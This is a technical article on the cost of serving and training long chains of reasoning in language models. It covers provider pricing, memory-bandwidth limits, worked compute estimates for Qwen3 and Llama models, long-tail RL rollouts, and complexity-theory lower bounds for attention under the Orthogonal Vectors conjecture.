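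In all three rows of the table, an output token costs five times as much as an input token. For Llama 3.1 70B on a Rubin GPU at the roofline's best speeds, writing a token at a length of 10,000 takes about 9 times as much GPU time as reading one in a prompt of that length, and at 100,000 it takes about 52 times as much. A provider that charged five times as much for output at every length would lose money on long chains with such a model, unless short requests made up for them. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the designs of these models, so we can't tell from the prices whether the companies subsidise long requests or the models have much smaller caches than Llama's. Flat prices are therefore poor evidence that long contexts cost little to serve.

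The discount on cached input is easier to explain, because the provider skips most of the prefill. The discount is 97.5% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 95% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Storing the text costs extra, and longer storage costs more. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price for five minutes and twice that price for an hour. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens for 30 minutes and $20 for 12 hours.

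These discounts matter most to users of agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly with a growing history. Sending Claude Fable 5.2 a history of 500,000 tokens costs $4.00 as new input and $0.10 from the cache. A hundred further calls would cost at least $10 in cache reads. The user pays for the whole history at every call, so the cost of a session grows roughly with the square of its length, even at a flat price per token.

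Providers also charge more for speed. Anthropic takes 50% off for requests that can wait and charges double for a fast mode of Claude Opus 5.5. Batching would produce this pattern, because requests that can wait are easy to group into large batches, which cost less per token, while small batches run each step faster.

### Finding out which limit applies

*How to Scale Your Model*, a 2025 textbook by researchers at Google DeepMind, names a chip's arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and total memory as the quantities that determine how well a model runs on it. An operator can usually tell from a server's behaviour which of them is the limit. Schreiber, writing for the AI company Aleph Alpha, explains that the time to the first token depends mainly on arithmetic speed, and the time between later tokens mainly on memory bandwidth.

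| Observation | Compute limit | Bandwidth limit | Capacity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware counters | Arithmetic units near their peak | Memory traffic near its peak, arithmetic units mostly idle | Memory full while requests wait |
| Longer texts | Time to first token grows faster than the prompt | Time between tokens grows as the chain gets longer | Fewer requests run at once |
| More users | Steps lengthen in proportion, total output stays flat | Steps lengthen with the total number of cached tokens, hardly at all if texts are short | New requests queue, or the server interrupts old ones and later recomputes their caches |
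| Cache stored in half as many bytes | Little change | Faster steps, if cache reads outweigh weight reads | Twice as many cached tokens fit |

The roofline predicts a step time that can be compared with a measured one. Suppose 32 users of Llama 3.1 70B each have 30,000 tokens of context. The weights and caches come to 456 GB, so the operator needs at least two Rubin GPUs to hold them. Together the GPUs can read that much in 11.9 milliseconds and do the arithmetic in 0.9 milliseconds. If the measured step takes about 13 milliseconds, memory bandwidth is the limit, and faster arithmetic would not help.

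A step of 40 milliseconds would suggest another cause, such as slow communication between the GPUs or poor placement of the cache. A B200 consists of two joined chips, each with its own half of the memory, and Singh calculates that a cache stored entirely in one half can be read at only half the advertised bandwidth.

The bandwidth estimate can also be too optimistic for a single user with a short text. Chen (2026) studied this case in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* for robots and other devices that serve one user at a time. Each step consists of many small operations, and the time the software takes to start them can exceed the time the chip spends reading from memory. A GPU with more bandwidth then helps little.

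## Estimating what a long chain of reasoning costs

The computation needed to solve a problem depends on the length of the prompt, the number of chains the model writes (its samples) and the length of each chain. The average length isn't enough for an estimate, because attention work grows with the square of the length. One chain of 32,000 tokens takes as many comparisons as 16 chains of 8,000.

### The formula for a whole problem

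Suppose a server processes a prompt of m tokens once and then writes S chains. With P, L and a standing for active parameters, layers and attention width as before, the expected number of FLOPs is

2Pm + 2Lam² + S × [2P × E(g) + 2La × (2m × E(g) + E(g²))].

E(g) is the mean chain length and E(g²) is the mean of the squared lengths. The mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so an estimate based on the mean alone is too low whenever the lengths vary. For memory traffic, each chain reads on average

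cache bytes per token × [m × E(g) + E(g²)/2].

The lengths have to be measured, because the output limit is a poor guide to how many tokens a model uses. *Kinetics*, by Sadhukhan and colleagues, estimates both averages from sampled chains. In one of its experiments, the limit was 32,768 tokens and the chains averaged 14,000 to 16,000. In a test described in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens added only 2.9 tokens to the mean length.

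Reasoning length is harder to measure in closed models because most providers hide the chain and show a summary instead. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* (mid-2025) used billed output tokens because some providers reported incorrect separate counts of reasoning tokens.

### A worked example

Suppose Qwen3-235B-A22B answers a 1,000-token question 16 times. The response lengths below are invented, but their distribution is modeled on measurements in *APRIL* (2025). More than half of the responses in that paper ended within a few thousand tokens, and a long tail ran almost to the limit, which was 32,768 tokens for one dataset.

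| Share of chains | Length | Share of all tokens | Share of comparisons within chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3,000 | 24% | 5% |
| 25% | 8,000 | 27% | 14% |
| 10% | 20,000 | 27% | 36% |
| 5% | 32,000 | 22% | 45% |

The mean length is 7,400 tokens, which squared is 54.8 million, but the mean of the squared lengths is 112.6 million, about twice as much. The longest 5% of chains account for nearly half of the comparisons, and a sample of 20 chains has a 36% chance of containing none of them, so a small trial can badly underestimate the number of comparisons.

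Per chain, the weights take 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs and attention takes 2.0 × 10¹⁴, or 38% of the total. Using the mean alone would give 1.1 × 10¹⁴ for attention, or 25%. The 16 chains and the prompt together take 8.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, with the prompt accounting for about half a percent.

To convert this to time, suppose the server decodes 256 such chains at once. The weights take up 470 GB, so each token's share of reading them is 1.8 GB, which adds up to 13.6 TB over an average chain. Cache reads add 12.3 TB. A Rubin GPU takes 1.35 seconds to read this data and 0.13 seconds to do the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth is the limit. The 16 samples therefore take about 21.5 seconds of GPU time. An estimate based only on the mean chain length would be about a fifth too low.

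A customer who pays a flat price per token can estimate the cost from the mean chain length. The 16 chains contain about 118,000 tokens, which would cost $4.74 at the output price of Claude Fable 5.2, however unequal their lengths are. But if the customer needs all the answers, for example to take a majority vote, the longest chain determines the waiting time, and there is a 56% chance that at least one of the 16 reaches 32,000 tokens.

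### How long chains are in practice

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort wrote 27,000 output tokens per task in its Intelligence Index. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score with 78,000. The company calculates these means by dividing all output tokens by the number of tasks, so they aren't enough to calculate the squared term in the formula.

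A task can also involve many separate calls to the model. On one set of office tasks, GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. A figure of 78,000 tokens per task is therefore an upper bound on the average length of a single chain, which may be much shorter.

Reasoning chains have become longer in some models and shorter in others. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported in 2025 that responses to benchmark questions were getting longer. Nous Research found that same year that newer versions of the open DeepSeek and Qwen models used more tokens than older ones, while newer closed models used fewer. The open models needed 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as the closed ones. In the September tests by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens per coding task as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

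The use of reasoning models has clearly grown, though. *State of AI* (2026) analysed traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. The share of tokens going through reasoning models rose from almost nothing in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the study.

Models can use very different numbers of reasoning tokens on the same question. When Nous Research gave several models a problem about apples on six trees, DeepSeek-R1-0528 used 3,104 reasoning tokens on average and gpt-oss-120b used 268. DeepSeek-R1-0528 therefore used about 12 times as many tokens and made about 134 times as many comparisons between them, a larger difference than most changes to the attention mechanism could make.

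A model uses far more tokens when it works as an agent than when it answers in a single call. *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026) had models write logical rules for answering questions about images and videos, either in one call or as agents with up to an hour. On the CLEVR images, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read about 7,000 tokens and wrote 2,900 in the single call, compared with 790,000 and 40,000 as an agent. On a video dataset, Sonnet's agent runs averaged 23.9 million input tokens and 156,000 output tokens.

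Most of that input is probably the same history, resent with each call. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the video run would cost $6.22 for output and at least $4.77 for input, which assumes every input token came from the cache. An agent working at this pace for four hours would write about 620,000 tokens.

### Kinetics: when a larger model is cheaper than a longer chain

A developer with a fixed budget can let a small model think for longer or use a larger model. Sadhukhan and colleagues studied this choice in equivalent FLOPs (eFLOPs), their unit that includes memory traffic. Without a prompt, and in the notation used here, their cost of one chain is

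2Pg + 2Lag² + I × (bytes of cache read).

I is the chip's peak speed divided by its bandwidth, or 208 FLOPs per byte for a Rubin GPU with 16-bit numbers. Attention in Llama 3.1 70B performs only 8 FLOPs per byte, so the memory term is 26 times as large as attention's arithmetic. With the memory term included, attention over a whole chain adds as much to the total as the weights do at about 4,000 tokens, compared with 108,000 when only FLOPs count. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, this length falls from about 29,000 tokens to about 2,000.

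The researchers tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and smaller Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They used problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US maths competition, and 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with NVIDIA's B200 as the reference chip. They varied the length of the chains and the number of samples per problem, and looked for the most accurate combination for each budget.

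Attention accounted for most of the compute, and including it changed which model was the best choice for a given amount of compute. If the estimate depends only on parameters and tokens, generating 8,000 tokens with a 14-billion-parameter model takes about as much compute as generating 24,000 with a 4-billion-parameter model, and 24,000 tokens are often enough for the small model to solve the problem. With attention's quadratic term included, the small model can generate only about 9,000 tokens with the same compute.

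Among the Qwen3 models, only those with 14 and 32 billion parameters gained enough from chains longer than 10,000 tokens to justify the extra computation. Below 14 billion, moving to a larger model was a better use of that computation. The same threshold appeared when the extra computation went to more samples instead of longer chains. Choosing models by eFLOPs instead of FLOPs reduced the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three.

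The threshold of 14 billion parameters is specific to Qwen3. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, the threshold was 7 billion, which the researchers attribute to the 7-billion model's unusually small cache. That cache takes 1.75 GB for 32,000 tokens, compared with 4.5 GB for Qwen3-8B and 6 GB for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A developer applying the result to a newer model should therefore compare cache sizes before parameter counts.

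A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers simulated an ideal form of sparse attention, in which the model reads only a fixed number of the most relevant tokens and finding them takes no computation. Without the quadratic term, the models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters became competitive again over a much wider range.

The cost formula leaves out the time needed to read the weights, assuming that a very large batch shares it. Sadhukhan and colleagues support this with a breakdown at a batch of about 4,000 requests. But 4,000 chains of 32,000 tokens would need about 32 TB of cache for Qwen3-32B, more than the 20.7 TB of memory in a whole Rubin rack. In the worked example above, with a batch of 256, reading the weights took slightly longer than reading the cache. Counting weight reads would raise the estimates for large models and weaken the case for them. The researchers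 say that small models may be the better choice on a personal computer, where weight reads can dominate.

The results for repeated sampling also depend on a perfect checker, because a problem counts as solved if any sample is right. Such a checker is realistic for code with good tests but not for most open questions.

Prucs and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about small models. In their tests, models with 1 to 8 billion parameters often matched models with more than 30 billion by writing longer chains, while still using less computation. But they counted only FLOPs, so *Kinetics* is probably the better guide for a busy data centre, where memory reads limit the speed of long chains.

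### Reinforcement learning on long chains

Reinforcement learning multiplies this computation. The model writes a group of answers to each problem (the rollout), a program scores them, and a training step makes the better answers more likely. *History Rhymes* (He, Li et al., 2025) reports that groups in production at ByteDance usually have 16 answers, and that a full training process goes through the same problems 50 to 100 times.

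Generating the chains, known as the rollout, takes about a quarter of the FLOPs but most of the time. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, He and colleagues found that the rollout took 84% of the time for a code model and 91% for a maths model, both with 32 billion parameters. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95%. The rollout is slow because decoding is limited by memory bandwidth, whereas the training step processes tokens in parallel, as prefill does.

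The chains also get longer as the model learns. In one run, the mean length rose from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps. If the spread of lengths grew in proportion, the last steps needed about a hundred times as many comparisons per chain as the first.

In the standard method, training can't start until every chain in the batch is complete, so a few very long chains, known as stragglers, delay the whole batch. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that the longest response in a batch was 25 to 32 times as long as the median. Sorting problems by difficulty doesn't fully solve this, because *DARTS* (2026) found that even among answers to a single prompt, the longest could be more than ten times the mean length.

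With the invented lengths from the worked example, a batch of 256 chains would almost certainly include one of 32,000 tokens. If all steps took the same time, each place in the batch would be in use for only 23% of the rollout on average. He et al. observed similar waste in practice, with the first GPU to finish standing idle for about 76% of the rollout.

*Taming the Long-Tail* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run from ByteDance's records. Training a 32-billion-parameter model for 385 steps took 11 days on 128 GPUs, or about 34,000 GPU-hours. In most steps, a few responses reached the maximum length while the majority stayed far below it.

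More efficient attention would solve only part of this problem. Suppose one chain of Qwen3-32B is still running at 32,000 tokens after all the others have finished. For each new token, the hardware reads about 64 GB of weights and 8 GB of cache, so removing attention would save about a ninth of the reading time. The main difficulty at that point is that the model must generate tokens one at a time.

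Engineers have therefore looked for ways to produce several tokens per pass. In speculative decoding, a small model or a stored text supplies guesses for the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. Hu et al. used a small draft model, trained on GPUs that had finished early, and made the whole training process 1.7 times as fast. He et al. took the guesses from the model's earlier answers to the same problem and could reuse 75% to 95% of the tokens in those answers. Together with better scheduling, this gave a speedup of up to 2.6 times.

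Rearranging the work saves less time. *BatchGen* (2026) spreads the last few chains over the idle GPUs and reduces their numerical precision, which cut rollout time by 5% to 10%. Other systems start training without waiting for the unfinished chains, but some of the answers then come from an outdated version of the model.

### Limits of cost and limits of ability

Many chains are too short for the quadratic term to matter much. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) measured reasoning on a language task at several effort levels. GPT-5.2 reached 7,611 tokens per trial, but no other model averaged more than 2,613 at any setting. For a 2,000-token chain, attention takes about 2% of the arithmetic in Llama 3.1 70B and 7% in Qwen3-235B-A22B. Cache reads can still matter at this length when the batch is large.

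Providers now also sell very long contexts as a standard product. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.6 models accept up to 1.05 million tokens and Claude models up to 1 million. This is good evidence that providers can afford to serve long contexts, but weaker evidence that they can afford to do so with dense attention. *DeepSeek-V4*, which offers a million tokens in an open model, uses an attention design that avoids most of dense attention's cost. Customers can also fill a million-token window with documents, which the model processes in parallel, whereas writing a million tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens per second would take almost three hours.

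Accuracy can also stop rising for reasons unrelated to how much computation reasoning takes. Prucs and colleagues let 19 models write until they stopped by themselves, and found that accuracy levelled off on every benchmark, with less computation on easier ones. 97% of the models used more computation on wrong answers than on right ones. Hard problems produce both long chains and errors, so this doesn't show that long chains cause mistakes. In the tests by Nous Research, the longest chains came from a puzzle with no solution.

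*A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) varied the limit on output tokens. GPT-5 needed a minimum number of tokens to work out the results of short programs in their normal form. With the same programs in an unfamiliar form, GPT-5 used more tokens but did not solve the task even with a higher limit. The smaller GPT-5-mini gained nothing from a higher limit.

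Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, go further and argue that accuracy must eventually fall. They tested seven models, none newer than OpenAI's o1-mini of 2024, on hard maths problems. Accuracy rose and then dropped as they took a majority vote over more chains or searched through more levels of intermediate steps. Their explanation is that each step adds some noise and magnifies earlier errors, which gives a maximum useful number of steps

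N* ≈ (1/2λ) × ln(1 + Ψ(e^(2λ) − 1)/σ²),

where λ is the rate at which errors grow, σ² is the noise added per step and Ψ is the error the task can tolerate. Because of the logarithm, better accuracy at each step helps only a little. If λ is 0.1, halving the noise adds at most 3.5 steps.

The formula assumes that errors keep growing, which may not hold for a model that corrects its mistakes. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested newer models on simple logical tasks of increasing size. GPT-5.2 stayed nearly perfect while its reasoning tokens grew in proportion to problem size, consistent with the paper's theory of how many tokens such tasks require. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to about 75% on the task of finding the majority value in a list, although it used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on lists of 101 items. A particular model may well have a maximum useful reasoning length for a given task,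 but the evidence for a universal maximum is weak.

A developer can tell the two kinds of limit apart by raising the output limit and checking how the chains end. If many chains hit the original limit and accuracy rises with the higher one, the output limit was restricting accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* gives an example in which going from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none. If the chains end before reaching the limit and raising it changes nothing, more efficient attention won't improve the answers. In another test from the same work, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens left 99.47% of 1,319 answers unchanged.

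Between these cases, more tokens still help, but by less and less. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that raising the model's effort setting from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, with about 2.5 times as many output tokens. Settings between 60 and 80 gave most of the maximum setting's accuracy with less than half its tokens. The last step up to the maximum made agent runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for marginal gains. With dense attention over an uninterrupted history, a run 1.7 times as long needs 2.9 times as many comparisons. A more efficient attention mechanism could therefore make that last step practical for more users, although the step would still add little to the score.

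## Checking how much of the cost is unavoidable

Complexity theory studies how much computation a problem requires. It includes results on whether chains of reasoning have to be long and whether attention has to take quadratic time. Nearly all these results assume a simplified Transformer or an unproved conjecture. Most papers on attention's computational requirements cite the same conjecture, which turned out to be false in October 2026.

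### What a chain adds to a single pass

A longer text adds comparisons inside each layer, which the chip can make in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps in one pass can build on earlier results. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers.

This is a problem for tasks with many dependent steps. Suppose each entry in a list gives the position of another entry, and the model has to start at the top and follow 1,000 of these pointers. The obvious method makes one jump at a time. Faster methods work on the whole list in parallel, but they still need more rounds as the number of jumps grows. A model that writes down each position avoids the problem, because each written token carries the earlier result back to the first layer. Over a chain of 30,000 tokens, Llama's layers run 2.4 million times in sequence.

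*Reasoning about Reasoning* summarises a 2024 result by Merrill and Sabharwal, who proved that a Transformer needs at most t tokens of reasoning to solve any problem that a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) solves in t steps. The proof leaves open whether fewer tokens would be enough.

### Tasks that need long chains

*Reasoning about Reasoning* proves minimum lengths for three tasks. The table gives the growth rates and leaves out constant factors.

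| Task | Question | Tokens needed | Tokens that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Do n bits contain more ones than zeros? | n | n log n |
| Triplet matching | In a list of n numbers, do the last one and two earlier ones add up to a multiple of m? | n | n |
| Graph reachability | In a network of N points and E links, does a path lead from one given point to another? | E | N² |

The proofs assume a bottleneck. Wherever the text is split, the model can get information about the first part while processing the second only from a summary with a fixed number of bits, prepared before it sees the second part, and from a fixed number of tokens that attention selects from the first part.

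For majority, the proof constructs many possible beginnings of a text, each with a different number of ones. All contain the same decoy tokens, placed so that attention always picks the decoys. If there are more beginnings than possible summaries, two of them must share a summary. Some ending makes the correct answers for these two differ, but the model has the same information in both cases, so it writes the same chain and gives the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. Each extra token of reasoning gives the model another chance to read something new, so the proof needs more decoys. The text has room for enough of them as long as the chain is shorter than some fixed fraction of n.

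Some tasks need much less. Following k pointers takes only k tokens, even in a far longer list.

The majority result depends heavily on the fixed size of the summary. A 7-bit summary could hold the number of ones among 101 bits, and the model could then answer with a single token. In principle, even one ordinary attention head could find the majority by giving every token the same weight, because its output would be the fraction of ones. Theorists also disagree about which tasks are hard. *Reasoning about Reasoning* counts parity (whether the number of ones is odd) among the tasks that need no chain, since one bit is enough to summarise any beginning of the input. Bavandpour and colleagues proved in 2025 that parity needs a chain whose length is proportional to n, but they assumed a Transformer in which each head reads only one token.

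Experiments provide some evidence for the bottleneck. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2's accuracy on all three tasks soon fell to random guessing, although the largest inputs had a size of only 101. GPT-5.2 was also tested with a word limit on reasoning in its visible answer. On triplet matching and reachability, it recovered only part of the lost accuracy with 50 or 100 words, but answered almost perfectly at the largest size with 200. Its hidden reasoning used considerably more tokens, so shorter chains are possible, but a fixed limit would eventually fail as the inputs grew.

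When a chain of reasoning grows in proportion to the input, the attention work grows with the square of the input's length. If a model counts the ones among n bits by writing one token per bit, each head makes about 1.5n² comparisons during the chain. An ordinary program counts them in n steps, so the quadratic work comes from how the model operates, and an agent that can run a short program avoids it.

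### The cost of one pass as a limit

Sikka and Sikka argued in 2025 that the amount of computation in a pass limits what a language model can do. Processing n tokens in a model of width d takes about n²d operations. They concluded that a model can neither carry out a task that needs more operations than this nor check a solution to one.

The argument applies to an answer given in a single pass. A chain uses many passes, each of which adds to the operations available. *Reasoning about Reasoning* uses the same argument to derive a minimum chain length. If every algorithm for a problem needs at least t(n) steps and a pass takes about n² steps, the chain needs at least about t(n)/n² tokens. A task that takes n³ steps is beyond a single pass, but a chain of about n tokens might be enough.

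By the cost formula for Llama 3.1 70B, a task that needs 10¹⁸ operations would require a chain of at least 820,000 tokens. That is more than the model supports, so the argument matters in practice for this task. But a Rubin GPU running an ordinary program at peak speed would do the same number of operations in about four minutes, and an agent can write and start such a program.

The operation count is also a poor guide to what one pass can do. GPT-5.2 failed at Majority without reasoning, even though the task takes only n steps, far below the limit of n²d.

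Unless P equals NP, no chain of polynomial length solves an NP-hard problem on every input, so some of the cost is unavoidable for these problems, which include many forms of scheduling and routing. For most everyday problems, the formula t(n)/n² gives no useful minimum, because researchers have hardly any proofs that a specific problem takes much more than n steps. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports the first superlinear lower bound for Boolean circuits, on the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. The bound is n times a power of log n, which is still far less than n².

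### How attention could solve Orthogonal Vectors

Dense attention makes a quadratic number of comparisons, but an algorithm might compute the same output without making them all. A head's input and output are lists of n short vectors, so their size doesn't rule out a method that takes time nearly proportional to n.

Theorists argue against such a method by showing that it would also yield a much faster algorithm for the Orthogonal Vectors problem, which decades of effort have failed to produce. The input is two lists of n vectors made up of zeros and ones, and the task is to decide whether a vector from one list and a vector from the other have a dot product of 0, meaning they never have a one in the same position. Checking every pair takes n² dot products. The Orthogonal Vectors conjecture is that no algorithm is much faster: for any exponent below 2, there is a constant c such that solving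 the problem for vectors with c log n entries takes longer than n to that exponent.

In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2025) show how a single attention head can solve the problem. They use a version with only one list, which is equally hard. Each vector v becomes a token whose key is v and whose query is −3 ln n × v. If two vectors have a dot product of x, their score is −3x ln n, and raising e to that score gives n^(−3x). This value is 1 for an orthogonal pair and at most 1/n³ for any other pair.

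The value of each token is the number of ones in its vector, written |v|. One extra token has an all-zero vector and a value of 0, which adds 1 to the sum that softmax divides by. The output for vector vᵢ is then

Σⱼ n^(−3 vᵢ·vⱼ) |vⱼ| / (1 + Σⱼ n^(−3 vᵢ·vⱼ)).

If some vector in the list is orthogonal to vᵢ, the output is at least 1/(n + 1). Otherwise, it is at most ℓ/n², where n is the number of vectors and ℓ is the number of entries in each. For 1,000 vectors with 20 entries each, the output is at least about 0.001 if there is an orthogonal vector and at most 0.00002 if there isn't, so checking the 1,000 outputs is enough to tell whether any vᵢ has an orthogonal vector in the list.

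Preparing the tokens and reading the outputs takes little time. An algorithm that computed attention in n^1.9 steps would therefore solve Orthogonal Vectors almost as quickly, and the conjecture would be false. Errors well below 1/n wouldn't affect the answer, so the argument also applies to approximate algorithms with errors that small.

### What the theorems rule out

*On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) proved the first bound of this kind for attention. The bound rules out any algorithm that takes n^(2−ε) steps, for some fixed ε above 0, when the head size d (the number of entries in a key) grows faster than log n. It covers exact softmax attention and approximations in which each output may be off by a fixed percentage, but not approximations with an error of fixed absolute size.

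Alman and Song showed in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023) that the difficulty of approximating attention depends on how large the entries in the queries, keys and values are. They studied heads whose dimension is proportional to log n and let B be the largest magnitude of any entry. If B grows more slowly than √(log n), their algorithm approximates attention in nearly linear time. Once B reaches a certain multiple of √(log n), no algorithm can approximate it in n^(2−ε) steps for any ε > 0, if the conjecture behind the proof is true.

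The threshold follows from the softmax formula. If one token's score among n exceeds all the others by s, that token gets half of the total attention weight when s is about ln n, or 11.5 for 100,000 tokens. When all the scores are much closer together than that, attention is a broad average, which a simple formula can approximate. Picking one token out of a long text requires larger differences, which put the problem in the hard range. A model needs this kind of sharp attention to recover a single number from an earlier step of its reasoning.

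Later papers ruled out several possible ways to avoid this cost. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) shows that, with the same head size and magnitude of entries, achieving even the weakest useful accuracy guarantee takes nearly quadratic time. In *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*, Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2025) allowed large entries and found that attention is hard even when the head size grows far more slowly than log n.

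Earlier bounds left open whether an algorithm could compute all 5,120 heads of Llama 3.1 70B together in little more time than one head takes. Saha and colleagues ruled this out by proving that a Transformer with L layers and H heads per layer needs about LHn² steps, assuming that finding an orthogonal triple in three lists of vectors takes about n³ steps. Their proof gives each head one vector from the third list, so each head solves a different problem.

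Saha and colleagues prove without such a conjecture that, when heads are as wide as the text is long, computing the model takes about LHn^ω arithmetic operations, where ω is the exponent for multiplying two n × n matrices. Their proof requires ω to be greater than 2, and Faisal reports that an OpenAI model has since proved it to be exactly 9/4. Real heads have around 128 entries, so Saha and colleagues' result doesn't apply to long texts.

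All these bounds are for processing n queries at once, as in prefill, but decoding is no easier. If a method could answer each new query from a stored cache in much less than n steps, it could be used n times to answer n queries in much less than n² steps.

Alman and Yu asked instead what a model could do without dense attention. Their tasks start from n documents, each reduced to a list of zeros and ones that records which keywords appear in it. The model has to find the two most similar documents, or the two least similar. Under the conjecture, no method solves these tasks in n^(2−ε) steps. Approximating the least similar pair is equally hard, because an orthogonal pair has a similarity of 0 and any multiple of 0 is still 0. One attention head with a small network before and after it can decide whether any pair's similarity is above or below a given threshold.

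This theorem sets a minimum on total time, and a chain of reasoning adds time. A model that does a small, fixed amount of computation per token could compare the documents pair by pair in its written reasoning, but 10,000 documents make about 50 million pairs. It would also have to store the documents, which is a separate difficulty for models that keep only a fixed-size summary of earlier text.

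### What the refutation of October 2026 changed

Most of these papers assume the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). It concerns k-SAT, the problem of finding values for v true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions with k variables each. Trying every combination takes 2^v steps. According to SETH, for every c below 1, there is some k for which k-SAT cannot be solved in 2^(cv) steps.

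In 2005, Williams showed that SETH implies the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture. The proof splits the v variables of a k-SAT problem into two halves, each with 2^(v/2) possible settings. Each setting becomes a vector with one entry per condition. The entry is 0 if the setting satisfies the condition and 1 if it doesn't. Two settings, one from each half, together satisfy every condition exactly when their vectors are orthogonal. Each half gives n = 2^(v/2) vectors, so an algorithm that solved Orthogonal Vectors in n^1.9 steps would solve k-SAT in about 2^(0.95v) steps for every k, which contradicts SETH.

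OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted SETH in October 2026. Chukhin (2026) explains in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique* that their algorithms count the solutions of a k-SAT problem in 2^(o(v)) steps, which is fewer than 2^(cv) for any c above 0 once v is large enough. Williams proved that a fast algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors gives one for k-SAT, but nobody knows how to go the other way. The refutation therefore doesn't settle the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture, which was still open in November 2026.

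Whether a bound on attention survives therefore depends on which problem its proof starts from. Duman Keles and colleagues start from Orthogonal Vectors. Alman and Song start from the problem of finding the nearest pair between two sets of vectors, which Rubinstein had proved hard in 2018. In *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, Huang and Chen (2026) trace Alman and Song's bound, and the one by Gupta and colleagues, back to Orthogonal Vectors.

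| Result | Conjecture in the statement | Starting point of the proof | What it rests on now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duman Keles and colleagues | SETH | Orthogonal Vectors | Orthogonal Vectors conjecture |
| Alman and Song | SETH | Nearest pair, through Rubinstein's theorem | Orthogonal Vectors conjecture |
| *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* | SETH | Nearest pair, through Rubinstein's theorem | Orthogonal Vectors conjecture |
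| Gupta and colleagues, slowly growing heads | SETH | Largest dot product between two lists | Orthogonal Vectors conjecture |
| Alman and Yu | SETH or Orthogonal Vectors | Orthogonal Vectors | Orthogonal Vectors conjecture |
| Saha and colleagues, small heads | SETH or three-list version | Three-list version | Three-list conjecture |

The three-list conjecture is a stronger assumption than the two-list conjecture. A fast algorithm for two lists would also speed up the search through three, because it could run once for each vector in the third list. The bound for whole models is therefore somewhat less secure than the bounds for single heads.

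The Orthogonal Vectors conjecture is less credible than it was in September 2026. SETH was a main reason to believe it, and related conjectures have been refuted too. Also in October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the 3SUM conjecture, which concerns the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refuted another in November.

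Some evidence for the conjecture doesn't depend on any other hypothesis. Chukhin proved that circuits of fixed depth need nearly n² gates to solve Orthogonal Vectors when the length of the vectors grows as a suitable power of log n. For vectors only slightly longer than log n, circuits of depth three need a number of wires proportional to n². However, such circuits are much weaker than real computers, and need an enormous number of gates even to compute parity.

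None of this makes attention faster. The reductions turn a fast attention algorithm into a fast one for Orthogonal Vectors, so even refuting that conjecture would only remove the barrier, without providing a faster method. The new k-SAT algorithms aren't practical either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables or conditions.

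### Fast algorithms for heads of a fixed size

The hardness results let the size of a head grow with the length of the text. In a real model the size is fixed, often at 128, and for any fixed size there are algorithms that beat n². Gupta and colleagues found one that takes about n^(2−1/d) steps, where d is the head size. In November 2026, Huang and Chen lowered the exponent to

2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1)

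for d of at least 2, where ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down.

Both algorithms use the fact that softmax gives low-scoring keys negligible weight. With 100,000 tokens, a key whose score is at least 18.4 below the highest has at most a hundred-millionth of the top key's weight. Together, such keys have at most a thousandth of the top key's weight, so the algorithms can ignore them. The remaining keys lie on one side of a flat boundary in d-dimensional space. The algorithms use geometric data structures to sum over these keys without visiting each one, and they approximate the exponential function with a polynomial.

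This works very well in two or three dimensions, but the advantage shrinks as the head's dimension grows. The last column divides n² by the new number of steps for a text of one million tokens, ignoring all other factors.

| Head size | Exponent | Ideal speedup at 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 8 | 1.60 | 250 |
| 16 | 1.78 | 22 |
| 64 | 1.94 | 2.3 |
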